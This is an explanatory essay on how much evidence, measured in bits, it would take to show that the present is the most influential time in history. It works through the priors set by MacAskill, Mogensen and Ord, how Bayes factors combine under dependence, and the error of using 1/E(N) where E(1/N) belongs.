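# How much evidence it would take to show that we live at the most influential time in history

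## The question, and how evidence is counted in bits

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we live at the most influential time there will ever be. The phrase comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. The hypothesis interests philosophers and donors who want their money to improve the distant future, since it bears on whether those donors should spend it now or save it for later generations to spend.

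The main objection to the hypothesis is that its starting probability is very low. Humanity may last for a very long time, in which case an enormous number of people will live and very few of them can be the most influential. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, William MacAskill (2020) calculates that, on one set of assumptions, the probability of the claim before any evidence is one in a hundred million. He doubts that the arguments in its favour are strong enough to overcome this. To judge whether he is right, we need to know how much evidence would be enough. Probability theory measures evidence in bits, and has a rule for adding them that is easy to break.

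### What Parfit and MacAskill claim

Parfit made the claim at least three times between 1984 and 2015. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and for that reason ranked the ethics of future generations as the most important part of moral theory. In *On What Matters* (2011) he called this period "the hinge of history". He wrote that the world had never changed as fast as in the last two centuries, and that people would soon have the power to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for a few more centuries, humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could spread through the galaxy. Parfit made his boldest version of the claim in June 2015, in a talk at the Oxford Union sponsored by the charitable-giving group Giving What We Can, where he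 suggested that this may be the most critical part of the history of the universe. He thought it fairly likely that no other intelligent beings exist in the observable universe. If so, only humans could found a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and they could also destroy that possibility.

MacAskill observes that Parfit's written work asserts the claim without arguing for it, and he finds only one argument in the talk. A large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, so the danger falls once people have settled others. Other writers have since argued for the claim more fully, citing dangerous technologies and the prospect of lasting control over the future.

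MacAskill's more exact version is that we are among the very most influential people out of the astronomical number who will ever live. He accepts "among the million most influential" as a reading of "among the very most influential". His claim is bolder than Parfit's because it covers only the lifetimes of people alive today, whereas Parfit spoke of the next few centuries. He narrows it because donors would get the same advice, to save their money, whether the peak of influence is a century or a thousand years away.

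Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points to a second difference, which he thinks means that MacAskill and Parfit are addressing different questions. MacAskill's wording assumes a vast future, whereas for Parfit, humanity's survival is what is at stake. Someone who knew that MacAskill's claim was true would know that humanity will last for a very long time, and so would see no urgency in preventing extinction this century. In a partial answer, MacAskill attributes to Parfit the conditional claim that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, people alive now are among the most influential ever. He argues that since it is hard to believe that civilisation is almost certain to destroy itself, Parfit should have given the unconditional claim a probability above 10%. This explains why Parfit needs the unconditional claim to be fairly probable, but it doesn't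 answer Mogensen's complaint about urgency. The choice of wording also matters a good deal to the prior, which is the probability of a claim before one takes a given body of evidence into account.

### Influentialness, and why donors care about it

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if somebody spends it directly at that time instead of investing it. In an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he called one time more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to an altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second. Both altruists are assumed to care about the very long run, and they must spend the resources on direct work.

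The definition suits the decision whether to spend money on doing good now or to invest it and spend it later. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning a real return of 5% a year is 17,000 times as large after 200 years. Much of that growth only keeps pace with the world economy, but if the return beats economic growth by one percentage point, the fund's share of the economy still rises sevenfold. A delay of two centuries matters little to someone who hopes to influence a future of billions of years, so waiting seems better unless the present offers opportunities that will not come again. If one ignores diminishing returns and the chance that the fund is lost, spending now is justified only if a pound does at least 17,000 times as much good today as in two centuries, or seven times as much if what counts is the donor's share of the world economy (own calculation).

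Under this definition, influentialness depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it, and on what they know. Somebody in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, counts as highly influential even if they never tried. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way to find this out, lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time and yet was not influential. Later generations may therefore be more influential than we are, even with worse opportunities, if they understand those opportunities better. MacAskill also allows influentialness to vary between people living at the same time. For example, a rural farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make the present special.

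Mogensen doubts that the line between spending and investing is clear enough to rely on here. MacAskill counts the time people spend winning over new altruists as investment. Yet when he argues that Europeans in 1600 had poor opportunities, he allows that their chance to shape lasting values may have been an exception, which treats changing values as direct spending. Counting any use of resources for a distant payoff as investment might fix the inconsistency, but then everything a donor does for the far future is investment, and there is no choice left between spending and investing. This is a serious problem for tracing how influence has risen or fallen over the centuries. It matters less for how much evidence the hypothesis needs, because the prior depends mainly on how many other times could be the most influential, and that number is the same however one ranks them.

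### From odds to bits

The calculations are easier in odds than in probabilities. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 10 is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The posterior odds are the odds once the evidence is in. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. If E is the evidence and H the claim, it is P(E | H) / P(E | not-H). (A footnote in MacAskill defines it instead as P(H | E) / P(not-H | E), which is the posterior odds. This is a slip, and the figures in his text make sense only on the usual definition.)

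Multiplication becomes addition when one takes logarithms:

log₂(posterior odds) = log₂(prior odds) + log₂(Bayes factor)

The last term is the number of bits of evidence. One bit doubles the odds, ten bits multiply them by about a thousand, and evidence against a claim has negative bits. I. J. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, calls this quantity the weight of evidence and traces its practical use to Alan Turing, who used it to break German naval ciphers in the Second World War. Turing worked in powers of ten and named his small unit the deciban, which is about a third of a bit. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good considers this about the smallest difference in evidence that people can perceive, so differences of a tenth of a bit are not worth arguing over.

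Suppose nine people hold keys to a workshop, and one of them left it unlocked last night (own example). With no other information, the odds that it was Anna are 1 to 8, or −3 bits. There are three clues: the radio is on her station, her mug is on the bench, and the heater is off, as she tends to leave it. Suppose each clue is twice as probable if Anna did it as if someone else did, and the clues are independent in either case. Each clue then doubles the odds, so 1 to 8 becomes 1 to 4, then 1 to 2, then even. The probability rises by unequal steps, from 11% to 20%, 33% and 50%, but each clue adds the same amount of evidence, one bit.

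Bits of evidence for a claim are added, and bits against it are subtracted. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, imagines a traveller waiting to be picked up by one of two friends, Andrew or Betty, who are equally likely to come. The car that arrives is blue, which is one bit against Betty. It honks, which is two bits for her, and it is on time, which is one more. The total is two bits in her favour, or odds of 4 to 1, so Betty is 80% likely to be the driver.

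Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable if the prior is low. Yudkowsky gives the example of an HIV screening test (he cites no source for the figures). About 1 in 100,000 of the blood donors had the virus, and a positive result was 500 times as probable for an infected donor as for an uninfected one. That is 9 bits of evidence against a prior of nearly −17 bits (own conversion), so a donor who tested positive still had less than a 1 in 100 chance of being infected. He also gives a more extreme case, with 5 bits of evidence and a prior of −30 bits. The evidence makes the claim 32 times as probable, but that only raises its probability from about one in a billion to about one in 34 million (own calculation).

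### When bits may be added

In the workshop, we stipulated that the three clues had nothing to do with one another. The exact condition is conditional independence. Two items are independent evidence if learning one does not change the probability of the other, both when we assume the claim is true and when we assume it is false. Both conditions are necessary, and people tend to forget the second.

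In the example of Anna's radio and mug, the two clues may be connected even if somebody else was the last to leave. Anna may still have spent the afternoon in the workshop, which would explain both. Someone who finds the mug should therefore expect to find the radio on her station too, even on the assumption that she is innocent. This is because "somebody else was last" covers several situations, including some in which both clues are likely and others in which neither is. Good reports a warning of this kind from the statistician Herman Rubin, that the condition usually holds only when both the claim and its denial are simple hypotheses, which assign definite probabilities to the evidence. The denial of the hinge of history hypothesis is far from simple. It covers every way history might go with its most influential moment at some other time, and every way people might still come to think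 that moment is now.

Independence is not a requirement for using bits at all. There is a rule that always holds, the chain rule:

bits from E₁ and E₂ together = bits from E₁ + bits from E₂ given E₁

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. If the claim is true, the probability of both items is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The same holds if the claim is false. Dividing the first product by the second and taking logarithms gives the two terms. When the items are conditionally independent, "given E₁" makes no difference, and the bits that each item would carry alone can be added. Otherwise, the second term depends on what the second item adds for somebody who already knows the first. It may add more than it would alone, if the two tend to occur together only when the claim is true. More often it adds less. At the limit,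 as Good notes, an item used twice adds zero bits the second time. He applies this to criminal trials, where a juror who counts against the accused both the police's suspicion and the evidence that caused it counts some of the evidence twice.

How much a second report adds depends on whether it is independent of the first, as an example of our own with invented figures shows. Suppose a rumour says that a minister has resigned, and the prior odds that it is true are 1 to 16, or −4 bits. A newspaper then reports the resignation. It would do so with probability 80% if the story were true and 10% if it were false, so the report multiplies the odds by 8, which adds 3 bits. A second, equally reliable newspaper carries the story too. If its reporters checked the facts separately, its report adds another 3 bits. If both papers copied the same agency report, then given the first story, the second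 would appear whether or not the minister had resigned, so its Bayes factor is 1 and it adds nothing. If the second paper copies the agency half the time and otherwise does its own checking, its report adds between 0 and 3 bits.

| How the second newspaper got the story | Bits it adds | Total bits | Probability of the resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reporters | 3 | 6 | 80% |
| Copies the agency half the time | 0.7 | 3.7 | 45% |
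| Always copies the agency | 0 | 3 | 33% |

Surprisingly, a paper that copies half the time (the middle row) loses more than three quarters of its evidential weight. If the story is false and the first paper has printed it, the second prints it 55% of the time, compared with 10% for a paper that always checks. Because the second paper so often prints the story when it is false, its report is only weak evidence that the story is true.

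Whether arguments are independent matters more as the list grows. Ten independent arguments of 3 bits each add up to 30 bits, which multiplies the odds by about a billion. If all ten repeat one underlying consideration, they add up to only 3 bits and multiply the odds by eight (own calculation). A reader may accept all ten arguments and still not know which figure is closer to the truth.

The case for the hinge of history hypothesis therefore depends on two quantities. The first is the number of bits needed, which is the logarithm of the target odds minus the logarithm of the prior odds. The second is the number of bits the evidence provides after accounting for dependence, which means counting for each item only what it adds to the items before it.

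## MacAskill's calculation from one in a hundred million to one in ten

### The self-sampling prior

The prior of one in a hundred million comes from two numbers and a rule that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. Under this rule, you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. If the class has n members and m of them have some property, your prior probability of having it is m/n. Mogensen gives the example of a party where the host secretly admires 4 of the 20 guests. A guest who knows only this should be 20% confident of being one of the four, and 5% confident of being the guest whom the host admires most. In one of MacAskill's examples, the prior probability that you are among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. Anything you know about how funny you are counts as evidence,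 which you use afterwards to update the prior.

According to MacAskill, most people who study this kind of reasoning accept the rule in some form. They disagree about whether to add a second rule, the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence that many people exist. MacAskill accepts both. The second rule cancels the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that humanity will probably die out soon. It does not help the hinge of history hypothesis, because you can still ask whether you are among the most influential people, however many there will be.

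The two numbers are how many people will live and how many count as "among the very most influential". MacAskill sets the second at a million. To estimate the first, he starts with the Earth, which will stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. Even if the population fell to a tenth of its present level, leaving what he estimates as a billion people per century, ten thousand trillion people would still be to come. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people at each star as on Earth, there would be a trillion trillion. One million out of a trillion trillion is one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to the chance of dealing a royal flush three times in a row from a well-shuffled pack.

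He then supposes that only a hundred trillion people are to come. This is a hundredth of his own figure for a shrunken population that never leaves the Earth, so he is being generous to the hypothesis. One million out of a hundred trillion is one in a hundred million, about the chance of winning the lottery, and he uses this prior in the rest of the calculation. The people who have already lived make almost no difference. Mogensen's conservative count is 100 billion, which adds a tenth of a percent to the total. (Harris, in *Summary*, a digest of the paper, gives the smaller case as a hundred million people to come. That must be a slip, since with a top group of a million it would make the prior 1 in 100.)

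MacAskill says that nothing too significant depends on choosing a group of a million people. This is true of modest changes, since a group ten times smaller would require 3.3 more bits of evidence. But a hypothesis about the single most influential person would require 20 more bits (own calculations).

Both priors assume a vast future. In Mogensen's notation, the rule gives the probability of being among the most influential people, given that n people will live. Priors that allow for early extinction can be far higher.

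### How many bits the claim needs

A probability of one in a hundred million is odds of 1 to 99,999,999, or −26.6 bits. MacAskill asks what it would take to reach a probability of 1 in 10, which is odds of 1 to 9, or −3.2 bits. The evidence has to make up the difference:

Bayes factor needed = (1/9) ÷ (1/99,999,999) = 11,111,111

log₂(11,111,111) ≈ 23.4 bits

This makes the Bayes factor about 11 million (own calculation), whereas MacAskill says 10 million. Harris shows that the smaller figure comes from dividing 1/10 by 1/100,000,000, which gives a ratio of probabilities instead of odds. The difference of 0.15 bits does not matter here, but it would for a higher target. To reach 90%, dividing the probabilities gives a factor of 90 million, while the correct figure is 900 million.

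The numbers also confirm that the definition in MacAskill's footnote 26 is a slip, because posterior odds of 10 million to 1 would mean near-certainty, and he is describing someone who ends up at 1 in 10. *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017), which MacAskill cites for the strength of a clinical trial, gives the usual definition in its first equation.

The table gives the requirement for each of his three population figures (own calculations).

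| People to come | Prior | Bits to reach 10% | Bits to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred trillion | 1 in 100 million | 23.4 | 26.6 |
| Ten thousand trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| A trillion trillion | 1 in a million trillion | 56.6 | 59.8 |

The choice of target probability affects the evidence required much less than the choice of population. On any of these priors, raising the target from 10% to 50% adds only 3.2 bits, and lowering it from 10% to 1% saves 3.5. The smallest and largest populations differ by 33 bits. MacAskill also mentions 8 billion other galaxies that humanity could reach, and settling those as densely would add another 33. One reader, in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, thinks it a shame that MacAskill gives no prior or posterior of his own. The missing prior matters more, because it determines whether reaching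 10% takes 23 bits or 57, while choosing any posterior between 1% and 50% changes the requirement by less than 7.

### What a randomised trial is worth

MacAskill thinks the arguments from dangerous technology and from lasting control over the future are too weak to meet even the smaller requirement. He calls them informal. They mostly concern events that have not happened, so they do not rest on data. They generally do not extend a measured trend or describe a well-understood mechanism, and few outside critics have examined them closely. He finds it hard to see why they should count for much more than a well-run randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, which has a Bayes factor of about 3. He adds that statisticians regard a Bayes factor of 100 as "decisive".

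The Bayes factor is only 3 because it compares how probable the trial's actual result is if the treatment works and if it does not, and a result that only just reaches a p-value of 0.05 is fairly improbable either way. A p-value of 0.05 means that if the treatment did nothing, a result at least this extreme would occur 5% of the time. This does not translate into odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the treatment, because "at least this extreme" includes many results more impressive than the one the trial produced.

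The Bayes factor for a given p-value depends on how large an effect one expects from a treatment that works. Benjamin and colleagues try several reasonable assumptions and get factors from 2.5 to 3.4 for a p-value of 0.05. One assumption is that a treatment that works has an effect the trial had a 75% chance of detecting, and is as likely to do harm as good. A result exactly at 0.05 is then about 2.7 times as likely if the treatment works as it is if the treatment does nothing (own calculation). Johnson (2013) reports that many statisticians have put the figure at 3 or 4 to 1, but he is also one of Benjamin's co-authors, so this is hardly an independent check.

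MacAskill's figure is therefore sound, but a trial like this is a weak standard of evidence. Benjamin and colleagues cite it as an example of how little evidence many sciences accept. They estimate that in psychology the prior odds of a tested effect being real are about 1 to 10, so that after a result at 0.05 the odds are still about 3 to 1 against it. Replication attempts are consistent with this estimate. In psychology, 24% of the findings with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 replicated, compared with 50% of those below 0.005.

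Learning that a trial's p-value was exactly 0.05 also provides weaker evidence than learning only that it was below 0.05. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) shows that, before anyone sees the data, the strength of evidence from a significant result is the trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) divided by its rate of false positives. With a power of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, a significant result is 16 times as probable if the effect is real as if it is not, which amounts to 4 bits of evidence. Someone who learns that the trial barely passed, as in the example MacAskill chose, has only 1.6 bits (own calculations).

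Scientists who test improbable claims require much more evidence. Benjamin and colleagues note that geneticists who search the whole genome require a p-value of 5 in 100 million, and particle physicists about 3 in 10 million. Under certain assumptions, their formula for the largest Bayes factor that a p-value can represent gives at most 19 bits for the geneticists' threshold and 16 for the physicists' (own calculations). Raising a claim from one in a hundred million to 1 in 10 takes 23.4 bits, so one such result is too little, but two independent ones could be more than enough. That much evidence is within the range of ordinary science, but it is harder to get for the hinge of history hypothesis because the evidence for it is not of this kind.

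### Three million times, or fifteen trials

MacAskill concludes that the arguments would need 3 million times the evidential weight of the trial. He divides a Bayes factor of 10 million by one of 3, which gives 3.3 million. The division is correct, but it is a misleading way to compare amounts of evidence, because Bayes factors multiply. Two independent trials with a factor of 3 each have a joint factor of 9, and three have 27. Dividing 27 by 9 would suggest that the third trial tripled the weight of the evidence, when it added only as much as each of the first two.

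In bits, the trial is worth 1.6 and the requirement is 23.4, so the requirement is about 15 times as large. Fifteen fully independent trials would meet it:

3¹⁵ = 14,348,907

Fifteen trials give more than the factor of 11.1 million needed, and raise the probability from one in a hundred million to 12.5%. Fourteen would raise it to only 4.6%, and seventeen would raise it past 50%. From the prior of one in a million trillion, it would take 36 trials to reach 10% (own calculations). If each trial had the lowest factor that Benjamin and colleagues give, 2.5, eighteen trials would be needed instead of fifteen, and with the highest, 3.4, fourteen would be enough.

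(Fifteen real trials of the same drug would be worth more than this. The first few would show whether the drug helps or harms and by roughly how much, and the later ones would then confirm a more exact prediction. The calculation here assumes that each trial still has a factor of 3 once the others are in.)

Counting in this way shows that there are two ways to reach the joint Bayes factor of 11 million, and that they require very different things of the evidence. It does not reduce the total amount of evidence needed, so anyone who doubted that the arguments could provide that much has no new reason to change their mind.

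The first way to get there is with a single overwhelming argument. The probability of the evidence cannot exceed 1 if the claim is true, so the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that evidence this persuasive would appear even if the claim were false. For a Bayes factor of 11 million, an equally persuasive argument would have to turn up at most once in 11 million cases where the claim was false. No informal argument about the distant future is anywhere near that reliable. MacAskill's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who relies on a single argument, even without his further charge that the hypothesis is "fishy" as well as improbable.

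The second way is to accumulate many modest arguments. An argument with a factor of 3 adds 1.6 bits. If it is sure to be available when its conclusion is true, its false-alarm rate can be as high as one in three, which means that clever people could find that sort of argument convincing a third of the time when its conclusion is false. Informal arguments may well meet this standard, and MacAskill seems willing to allow them something like it when he compares them to a trial. He does not consider the combined effect of fifteen such arguments.

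Fifteen arguments is a lot, however, and each has to be worth 1.6 bits to someone who already accepts the other fourteen. If several of them rest on the same mistake, the total shrinks, just as it does when correlated trials share a flaw. The list must also include evidence against the hypothesis. Benjamin and colleagues warn that each published result is less credible when a field publishes only its successes, and the same is true of a list of reasons why our time is special if nobody looked for reasons why it is ordinary. MacAskill himself gives one reason on the other side, which is that people's influence has grown with their scientific and moral knowledge, so he expects later generations to have more of it than we do. If this is worth 3 bits against the hypothesis, it cancels about two of the trials (own calculation).

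### Which century, and which person

So far, the prior has been a single number, but it combines two separate questions. One is whether the most influential people live in this century. The other is whether, if they do, you are one of them. At today's population level, MacAskill's figures imply about 10 billion people per century, so a hundred trillion people would fill 10,000 centuries. The prior then divides into two equal parts (own calculation):

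- which century: 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits
- which person within the century: a million out of 10 billion, which is also 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits

The division assumes that the million most influential people all live in the same century. If they were spread evenly over ten centuries, 3.3 bits would move from the first part to the second, and the total would stay the same.

The second part needs no argument about the course of history, because MacAskill's farmer in the Central African Republic differs in fairly ordinary ways from somebody who could use the opportunities of the present: wealth, education and aims. Influentialness is the good that each unit of resources can do, and a rich person's pound buys no more than a poor person's. Wealth therefore matters only indirectly, by giving access to the organisations and experts through whom a pound might affect the distant future. Education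 helps in judging which of them to trust. Aims matter because MacAskill is asking who should hold the resources. He suggests thinking of people, "somewhat cold-heartedly", as machines for converting resources into good outcomes, and someone with no interest in the distant future is unlikely to use resources to improve it.

A few such facts are enough, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that one person in ten has money to give away, that one in ten of those has the education to follow research on threats to civilisation, and that one in a hundred of those wants to spend money on the distant future. Then one person in 10,000 meets all three conditions, or a million out of 10 billion. The correlation between wealth and education doesn't affect this result, because the second and third fractions apply only to people who meet the earlier conditions. Suppose also that half of the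 century's million most influential people belong to this group. If this is the most influential century, a member of the group has an even chance of being among them. The odds have risen from 1:9,999 to 1:1, a gain of 13.3 bits.

The real fractions may differ, but the kind of evidence would be the same. People can check their own income, schooling and intentions without a theory of where history is going. When MacAskill writes that "you and I" may be among the million most influential people, he is addressing readers of a philosophy paper about how to help the distant future, and most people don't read such papers.

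These facts have to be about a person's standing among their contemporaries. If future people are all richer and better educated than anyone alive now, as MacAskill expects, a university degree would not distinguish its owner from most of the people who will ever live. Being unusually well placed for one's own time is equally rare in every century, and a rich, well-educated altruist in the year 5000 could claim the same 13.3 bits. It therefore cannot help to show that this century is the important one.

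The reader in the example still needs evidence that this is the right century. If it is, they have only an even chance of being among the million most influential people ever, so to have a 10% chance overall they need a 20% chance that this is the right century. Raising that probability from 1 in 10,000 to 20% takes 11.3 bits of evidence, a little over seven trials' worth instead of fifteen (own calculation). This is much less evidence than MacAskill's 10 million suggests, and it is also the part that matters to a donor who already knows who they are and is deciding whether to give now or later.

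The reduction is much less impressive if a trillion trillion people are to come. The question about the person still requires 13.3 bits of evidence, since this century's population is the same, but the question about the century now requires 46.5 (own calculation). Facts about a donor's wealth, education or aims can't supply any of those 46.5 bits.

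## Other starting probabilities and the bits each requires

A donor who knows how they compare with their contemporaries still has to ask whether this century is the most influential, and the answer depends heavily on the starting probability, or prior. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on threats to humanity's survival, proposes a method that puts the prior as high as 1 in 40. The table compares this with other priors for the same question (own calculations).

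| How one sets the prior | Prior for this century | Bits to reach 10% | Bits to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One century out of an expected million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 16.8 | 19.9 |
| Self-sampling, with a hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 10,000 | 10.1 | 13.3 |
| Jeffreys prior, 2,000 past centuries | 1 in 4,002 | 8.8 | 12.0 |
| Laplace's rule, 2,000 past centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
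| Jeffreys prior, weighted by population | about 1 in 40 | 2.1 | 5.3 |

Every row excludes the 13.3 bits for identifying which person, so none of these figures is comparable with the full 26.6 bits for one in a hundred million. Reaching 10% takes eleven independent trials with a Bayes factor of 3 from the starting probability in the top row, and two from the one in the bottom row.

The prior of one in a million comes from a passage in MacAskill's 2019 forum post that Mogensen quotes. Stars may stop forming in about a trillion years, or ten billion centuries. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, the expected number of centuries to come is at least a million. MacAskill concludes that this century has a one-in-a-million chance of being the most influential. That last step is a mistake, for a reason Mogensen gives, discussed below.

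### Laplace's rule and Ord's proposal

Ord objects to spreading the probability evenly over all future centuries because this requires choosing an end date, which is mostly guesswork. It also ignores that some events, such as human extinction or a group taking permanent control of the future, can happen only once. A distant century can therefore be decisive only if no earlier century was. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening in each century until it occurs, the first century has a 1% chance of being the decisive one, the hundredth has 0.37%, and the five-hundredth has less than 0.01% (own calculation).

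Nobody knows the true chance per century, so Ord needs a rule for events that have never happened. FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, reports a seminar in which he described one, the law of succession of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It starts from the assumption that the event has the same unknown chance p in every century, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The probability of n centuries without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long quiet record makes small values of p more likely. Averaging p over the revised distribution gives the probability for the next century:

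P(event in the next century) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Adding two imaginary centuries to the record, one with the event and one without, gives the same result. The probability is 1/2 with no record, 1/3 after one century without the event, and lower after each further century without it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If none of them contained a decisive event, the probability for this century is 1 in 2,002.

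Ord prefers a variant named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys. He thinks that the true chance is more likely to be close to 0 or close to 1 than somewhere in between, and the Jeffreys prior gives those extremes more weight. Its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which has the shape of a bucket. It adds only one imaginary century to the record, in which the event half happens, and the formula becomes

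P(event in the next century) = (0 + ½)/(n + 1) = 1/(2n + 2)

For 2,000 quiet centuries, this probability is 1 in 4,002, about half of Laplace's figure. This rule therefore requires about one more bit of evidence than Laplace's.

Measuring history in lives instead of years, as Ord suggests, changes the starting probability much more. He estimates that one in twenty of all people who have ever lived are alive now. The past is then about twenty times as long as the present generation, and the Jeffreys formula with n = 20 gives 1 in 42, which he rounds to 1 in 40. Laplace's rule gives about 1 in 20. Mogensen's figures of 100 billion people who have ever lived and 7.7 billion alive now give a higher Jeffreys prior of 1 in 26 (own calculation).

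Counting lives reduces the evidence required by 6.7 bits, but I expect critics to attack this step if we are measuring influentialness. More people probably means more chances to invent a decisive technology. But MacAskill argues that a unit of resources does more good when civilisation is small, because it is a larger share of the whole. A crowded century may therefore be more likely to contain the decisive event while giving each donor less influence over it.

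The century version has a similar gap, because both formulas give the probability of a decisive event, which is not quite the probability that this is the most influential century. MacAskill points out that a high risk of extinction would be only of historical interest if nobody could reduce it. If people can affect only half of such events, the claim needs one more bit of evidence (own calculation).

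Without the population weighting, Ord's and MacAskill's priors are close. The century part of MacAskill's more generous prior is only 1.3 bits lower than Ord's. The gap grows when the future is larger. With a trillion trillion people to come, the self-sampling rule requires 46.5 bits of evidence to give this century a 50% chance of being the most influential, while Ord's prior still requires 12.0 because his formula uses only the length of the past.

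### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring and deals with it in a footnote. He states his several technical complaints in one sentence, so the figures below are our own.

The Jeffreys prior depends on the reference class, which here means the point from which we start counting. If we begin with farming, roughly 100 centuries ago, the prior is 1 in 202. If we begin with the genus *Homo* and date it to two million years ago, the prior is 1 in 40,002, a difference of 7.6 bits. Ord replies that the starting date matters little if we count people instead of centuries, because early populations were tiny. The self-sampling prior is at least as sensitive to where we stop counting, since MacAskill's smallest and largest population figures were 33 bits apart.

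MacAskill also objects that the rule assigns inconsistent probabilities when applied to several hypotheses. No religious movement has ever taken permanent control of the world, and neither has any secular one. Because neither event has happened, the rule gives each a probability of 1 in 4,002, and it gives the same probability to the more general event that some movement takes control. But the general event must be at least as probable as the two specific ones combined. With the population-weighted prior, fifty rival kinds of permanent control would have a combined probability of more than 100%. Ord proposes giving each hypothesis its own starting estimate, for instance by asking how long one would wait for an even chance of the event, and using the rule only to revise that estimate as time passes. This restores consistency, but the starting estimate then comes from judgement rather than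 the formula.

The complaint about the past is harder to answer. MacAskill says that Ord's method would have predicted that the most influential people had very likely lived already. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event is 1 in 2,001. Under the Jeffreys prior it is about 1 in 79, and if we count lives it is 1 in 8. Anyone who thinks that no such event has happened therefore has 3 to 11 bits of evidence against the rule, compared with one under which we would expect a quiet past. One could reply that the event did happen, perhaps when the world religions formed, but then the most influential time is behind us and the hinge of history hypothesis is false.

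Finally, MacAskill objects that Ord treats "most influential" differently from other superlatives, such as "funniest" or "most beautiful". If the first human being had applied Laplace's rule to "funniest", she would have given herself an even chance of being the funniest person who would ever live, which is absurd. I don't find this objection decisive, because a funny person doesn't stop funnier people from being born later, whereas extinction and permanent control do prevent later events of the same kind. The objection fails to the extent that influence comes from events that can happen only once.

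MacAskill agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he thinks the reasons for this are evidence and should not be built into what he calls the fundamental prior. He treats the once-only point separately, using the economist Philip Trammell's model of when to give money. In that model, the yearly risk of extinction or lasting control by some group affects how heavily a donor should discount the future, but doesn't change influentialness. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* calls this odd, given how little MacAskill uses the model elsewhere. For a donor, it makes no difference whether the risk is counted in the discount rate or in influentialness, as long as it is counted. If the risk is 10% per century, waiting two centuries loses 19% of the expected value (own calculation). But a reader who looks only at the probability of the hypothesis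 will not see this loss.

### The average of 1/N

The figure of one in a million comes from a mistake in handling our uncertainty about how long the future will be. It is a mistake even if we accept self-sampling, and it is unrelated to Ord's rule.

Suppose you hold one ticket in a raffle with one prize (own example). The organisers have sold either 10 tickets or 990, and both are equally likely. Your chance of winning is about 1 in 20, the average of a 1 in 10 chance in the small raffle and a 1 in 990 chance in the large one. Nearly all of that chance comes from the small raffle. Dividing 1 by the expected number of tickets, 500, would give a much lower figure of 1 in 500, which is wrong.

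Mogensen gives the general proof. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions and including those alive now, and let F be the claim that you are among the million most influential of them. If we knew that N was some number n, the self-sampling assumption would give

P(F | N = n) = 1/n

We don't know N, so we weight each possible value by its probability and add up:

P(F) = Σ P(F | N = n) P(N = n) = Σ (1/n) P(N = n) = E(1/N)

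The prior is therefore the expectation of 1/N, or E(1/N). The forum post mistakenly used 1/E(N), which is smaller than E(1/N) unless N is known exactly, and so makes the prior too low. Mogensen credits William Kiely with making similar points in the online discussion of the post.

The size of the underestimate depends on how long civilisation lasts in the shorter futures. In the post's own example, the 0.01% chance of lasting ten billion centuries accounts for the whole million expected centuries, yet it contributes only one part in a hundred trillion to the prior. Almost all of the prior comes from the other 99.99%, which the calculation leaves out. If civilisation lasted 10,000 centuries in those cases, the expected number of centuries would still be about a million, but the correct prior would be 1 in 10,000 (own calculations).

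In Mogensen's more dramatic example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, you have a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. Multiplying by 10% gives a prior of at least 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion. Raising the prior to 10% then takes 13.1 bits of evidence instead of 56.6 (own calculations).

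The effect is even larger for the question about the century. If there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential of the centuries that remain, because a last century would be the only one remaining. Reaching the 10% target would then require no evidence.

The prior of 1 in 77,000 comes almost entirely from the possibility that the present generation is the last. Suppose that if it is not the last, a trillion trillion people will follow. The long future then contributes about one part in 14 trillion of the prior (own calculation). Anyone who learned that they were among the million most influential people should therefore be almost certain that nobody comes after them, just as the winner of the raffle should conclude that it was the small one. For anyone who assumes a vast future, as MacAskill does in his 2020 paper,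 the prior is still one in a million trillion. Mogensen's proof refutes the earlier figure but not this one.

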